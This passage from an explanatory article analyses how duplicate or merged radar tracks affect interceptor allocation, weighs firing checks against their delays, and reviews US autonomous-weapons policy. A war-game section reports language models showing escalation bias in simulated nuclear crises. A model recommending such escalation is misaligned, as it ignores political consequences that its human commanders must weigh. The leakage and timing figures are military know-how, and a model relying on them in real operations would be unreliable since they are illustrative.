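When interceptors are spread evenly across tracks, the duplicates still waste ammunition, but every drone meets at least one interceptor. This protection disappears when there are fewer interceptors than tracks. With ten interceptors and 12 tracks, two tracks get no interceptor, and in the worst case 2.96 drones get through instead of 1.98.

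Batteries also have to avoid choosing the same targets. Hong gives an example with ten threats and 21 interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of hitting its target. On average, 0.37 threats get through if the interceptors are spread evenly across the threats, and 1.74 get through if they are assigned at random. Batteries that choose targets without coordinating would come closer to the random result. Duplicates make coordination harder, because two batteries that hold one drone under different track numbers may each treat it as a separate target.

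All these figures are based on the assumption that an interceptor fired at a duplicate still finds the drone. If the duplicate is so far from the drone that the interceptor misses, the worst case under the original rule rises from 2.21 to 2.54. Four spurious tracks would have the same effect.

The result changes most when the battery has time to look between shots. Suppose it fires one interceptor at each track, waits, and fires once more at each track that remains. With a correct picture, it uses 10.4 interceptors on average and 0.72 drones get through. With four duplicates, it uses 13.9 and only 0.39 get through, because it fires extra shots at the duplicated drones and still fires at every other drone. The only drawback of the duplicates in this case is that the battery uses three or four more interceptors.

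A battery can often wait like this against slow drones, but it has much less time against a ballistic missile. If the missile approaches at 1.5 km/s and the battery launches when it is 60 km away, an interceptor averaging 1 km/s meets it after 24 seconds. If that interceptor misses and the battery takes five seconds to assess the result before launching a second, the second will meet the missile less than 7 km from the launcher.

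### When merging hides a drone

Software that merges tracks too readily makes the opposite error. Suppose it merges two of the eight drones into one track. The battery fires 14 interceptors at seven tracks. If both interceptors sent at the merged track head for the same drone, the other gets through unopposed, and the expected total getting through is 7 × 0.09 + 1 = 1.63. The battery still has six interceptors, but its screen shows no further track to fire them at.

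With 24 interceptors, by contrast, the battery could fire at all 12 tracks in the duplicate example. It would use eight more interceptors than necessary, and an average of 0.39 drones would get through. Duplicates are therefore preferable to merged tracks when interceptors are plentiful, but when they are running out, either error can leave a drone with nothing fired at it.

The software can keep a suspected duplicate track but assign interceptors to it last, rather than deleting it or treating it as a full target. In the example with 20 interceptors, the battery would fire 16 at the eight drones' original tracks and the last four at two of the suspected duplicates. On average 0.56 drones would get through, the best that the two-per-track rule can achieve with these 12 tracks. If one of the four suspected duplicates were actually a ninth drone, it would still have an even chance of being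 engaged. This approach requires the association software to pass on how likely it is that two tracks are one object, which a yes-or-no gate doesn't do.

### What published simulations leave out

No published simulation appears to vary the number of tracks per aircraft and report how many interceptors were wasted, how many friendly aircraft were lost or how many attackers got through. Armed forces may well have run such simulations, since the inputs are simple. The ACES simulation described earlier, which doesn't assume a perfect picture, would be suitable.

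Most research on weapon assignment assumes that the picture of targets is already complete. Hong lists three decades of work that adds decoys, mixed weapons or feedback between shots to the basic problem. Models with decoys come closest to representing an inflated count, but they fit spurious tracks better than duplicates. An interceptor fired at a duplicate may still destroy the real attacker, while one that hits a decoy leaves the attacker untouched.

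Friendly losses are harder to estimate because identity errors on two tracks of the same aircraft aren't independent. If they were, and each track had a 1% chance of being labeled "hostile", an average of 0.2 out of 20 friendly aircraft would have a hostile track with one track each, and 0.4 with two. But a broken transponder would affect both tracks, so the duplicate would add little risk. If instead the software attached the IFF reply to only one track, nearly every duplicate would appear as an unknown aircraft, and the risk to friendly jets would depend mostly on what crews do with unknowns.

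Any published figure would also need checking against real engagements. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have ever been adequately validated. A model of how a crew decides to fire at an unknown track is not based on physics, unlike a model of an interceptor's flight.

### War games with language models

Researchers have also begun to use language models to assign interceptors to targets. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), each interceptor goes to exactly one target, and each target ideally receives at least one interceptor. A duplicate would count as another target needing an interceptor, unless the model identified it as a duplicate.

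War games test models in a different role, as a commander or a commander's adviser. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, says that leading language models showed "pronounced escalation bias" in simulated nuclear crises when time was short. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute such recommendations to models optimizing for tactics and giving too little weight to political consequences. The memo also says that Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of Maven Smart System, which can receive Link 16 messages.

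The finding is relevant to false alarms because an inflated count would reach such a model when time is shortest. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention no game that varied the number of reported threats, and none appears to have been published. So it is unknown whether a language model would recommend a stronger response to eight missiles shown as 12 tracks than to eight shown correctly. Nuclear crisis games are also a poor guide to a battery's decisions, since the players choose between national policies rather than between tracks.

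Researchers could test this easily by running the same simulated crisis many times, changing only the count. The format of the report would matter a great deal, because a model given only the words "twelve hostile tracks" cannot find the duplicates, while one given positions, times and sources might detect that four pairs of tracks move together.

### Checks before firing and the time they take

A drone at 50 m/s that a radar detects 15 km away leaves five minutes to act. A ballistic missile at 1.5 km/s that appears at 60 km leaves 40 seconds. Checks that suit the drone can be useless against the missile. The delays in this table are illustrative:

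| Check | Works best against | Can miss | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera confirms each track | spurious tracks, wrong identity | duplicates | 5 s per track, 60 s for 12 |
| Minimum track quality | short-lived spurious tracks | duplicates from precise but misaligned radars | 30 s for three more radar sweeps |
| Limit on interceptors per cluster of tracks | duplicates | real attackers flying close together | none for the first shots |
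| Human approval of each track | errors that other evidence exposes | errors with no visible sign | 5 s per track, 60 s for 12 |

A camera is useful because its errors have different causes from a radar's. Officers in 1960 and 1983 also relied on evidence from outside the sensor that had raised the alarm. But a camera with a narrow view can wrongly confirm a duplicate track. If the operator points it at each of two tracks 300 m apart in turn, the same drone may be in view both times. The operator needs a view wide enough to cover both positions at once.

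Requiring a minimum track quality does little to prevent an inflated count, because misaligned radars and double counting can both leave duplicates with a high stated quality. A strict minimum mainly rejects faint targets, including small drones. Waiting for three more sweeps would also use up 30 of the missile's 40 seconds.

Salvo limits work better if they apply to a group of neighbouring tracks. The battery could fire at most two interceptors at any cluster until it has seen the result. In the drone example, it would fire 16, the same number as with a correct picture, and keep four in reserve. The limit is dangerous when two real missiles fly close together, as reportedly happened over Ukraine in 2025. One of them would get no interceptor of its own until the battery had assessed the first shots, 29 seconds after launch in the ballistic example.

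If a person must approve each track, approval time grows with the number of duplicates. An operator could approve the whole raid in five seconds, but that would approve the duplicates too, and automation bias makes a quick approval an even weaker check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. That is reasonable for a planned strike on a building, but 12 incoming missiles would arrive before the operator finished reviewing them.

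US policy may be moving away from having a person approve each action. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine also states that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas.

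In the drone example, a check that removed all four duplicates would lower the average number of drones getting through from 1.16 to 0.72, a reduction of 0.44. Each drone that gets too close to engage while the check is running adds 0.91 to that average. The check is therefore worth making only if the delay lets, on average, fewer than about half a drone get too close. Although spreading interceptors evenly uses four extra interceptors, it achieves nearly the same reduction with no delay, so a battery facing fast attackers should change its firing rule before it adds another check.

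### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Testing happens before an attack, so it adds no delay during one. The main US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track, identify and rank potential targets automatically.

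Both kinds must go through rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic tests against an adapting enemy. The tests must include analysis of unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, engineers must test further changes to make sure safety features still work. The armed service that owns a system must watch for changes in the system's design or surroundings that call for new tests.

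The directive sets no limit on duplicate or spurious tracks. It requires unintended engagements to be kept to "acceptable levels" and leaves the measures and thresholds to Pentagon officials. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Firing on a misidentified friendly jet clearly fits that definition. If a system fires four interceptors at one hostile drone, that probably doesn't count, because the drone was an intended target, even if another drone gets through as a result. A tester could therefore find no unintended engagements in a system that wasted a third of its ammunition. The directive's broader definition of "failure" covers software errors and decoys, so testers have grounds to measure duplicates if they choose.

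Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Systems that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or saturation attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they engage only materiel, such as drones and missiles. These exempt systems are the most likely to face many tracks at once. They must still be tested, but senior reviewers don't have to verify before fielding that someone will monitor changes in "data inputs", such as the connection of a misaligned radar.

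The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing section. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI legislation.

Fusion software may fall outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive covers tracking software inside a Patriot battery as part of the weapon, but it may not cover a separate program that fuses data for several units and recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it doesn't reach decision-support systems of this kind and want it extended to them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a related proposal to treat the software chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system in its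 own right. This would be an improvement for target counts, since an error in a shared picture can affect every weapon that receives that picture.

The text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026 (by 3 September) and annual reviews afterwards. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. No public version appears to have followed, so the January 2023 version is still the latest. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) also named that version as the most recent.

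The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI plan, but GAO found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The office responsible had filled three of its ten authorized positions.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including target identification and decision aids. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample was small, since there are more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But monitoring after deployment matters especially for duplicates, because a radar aligned correctly during a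 test can be misaligned at its next site.

There is particular pressure to get counter-drone systems to units quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The memorandum concerns approval to field equipment, not decisions made in the seconds before a launch. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must accept one another's test results. These rules make sense for a launcher or an interceptor, which should work the same way at every base. But a test at one base can't show that the radars at another are aligned, so each unit would still have to check its own radars after setting them up.
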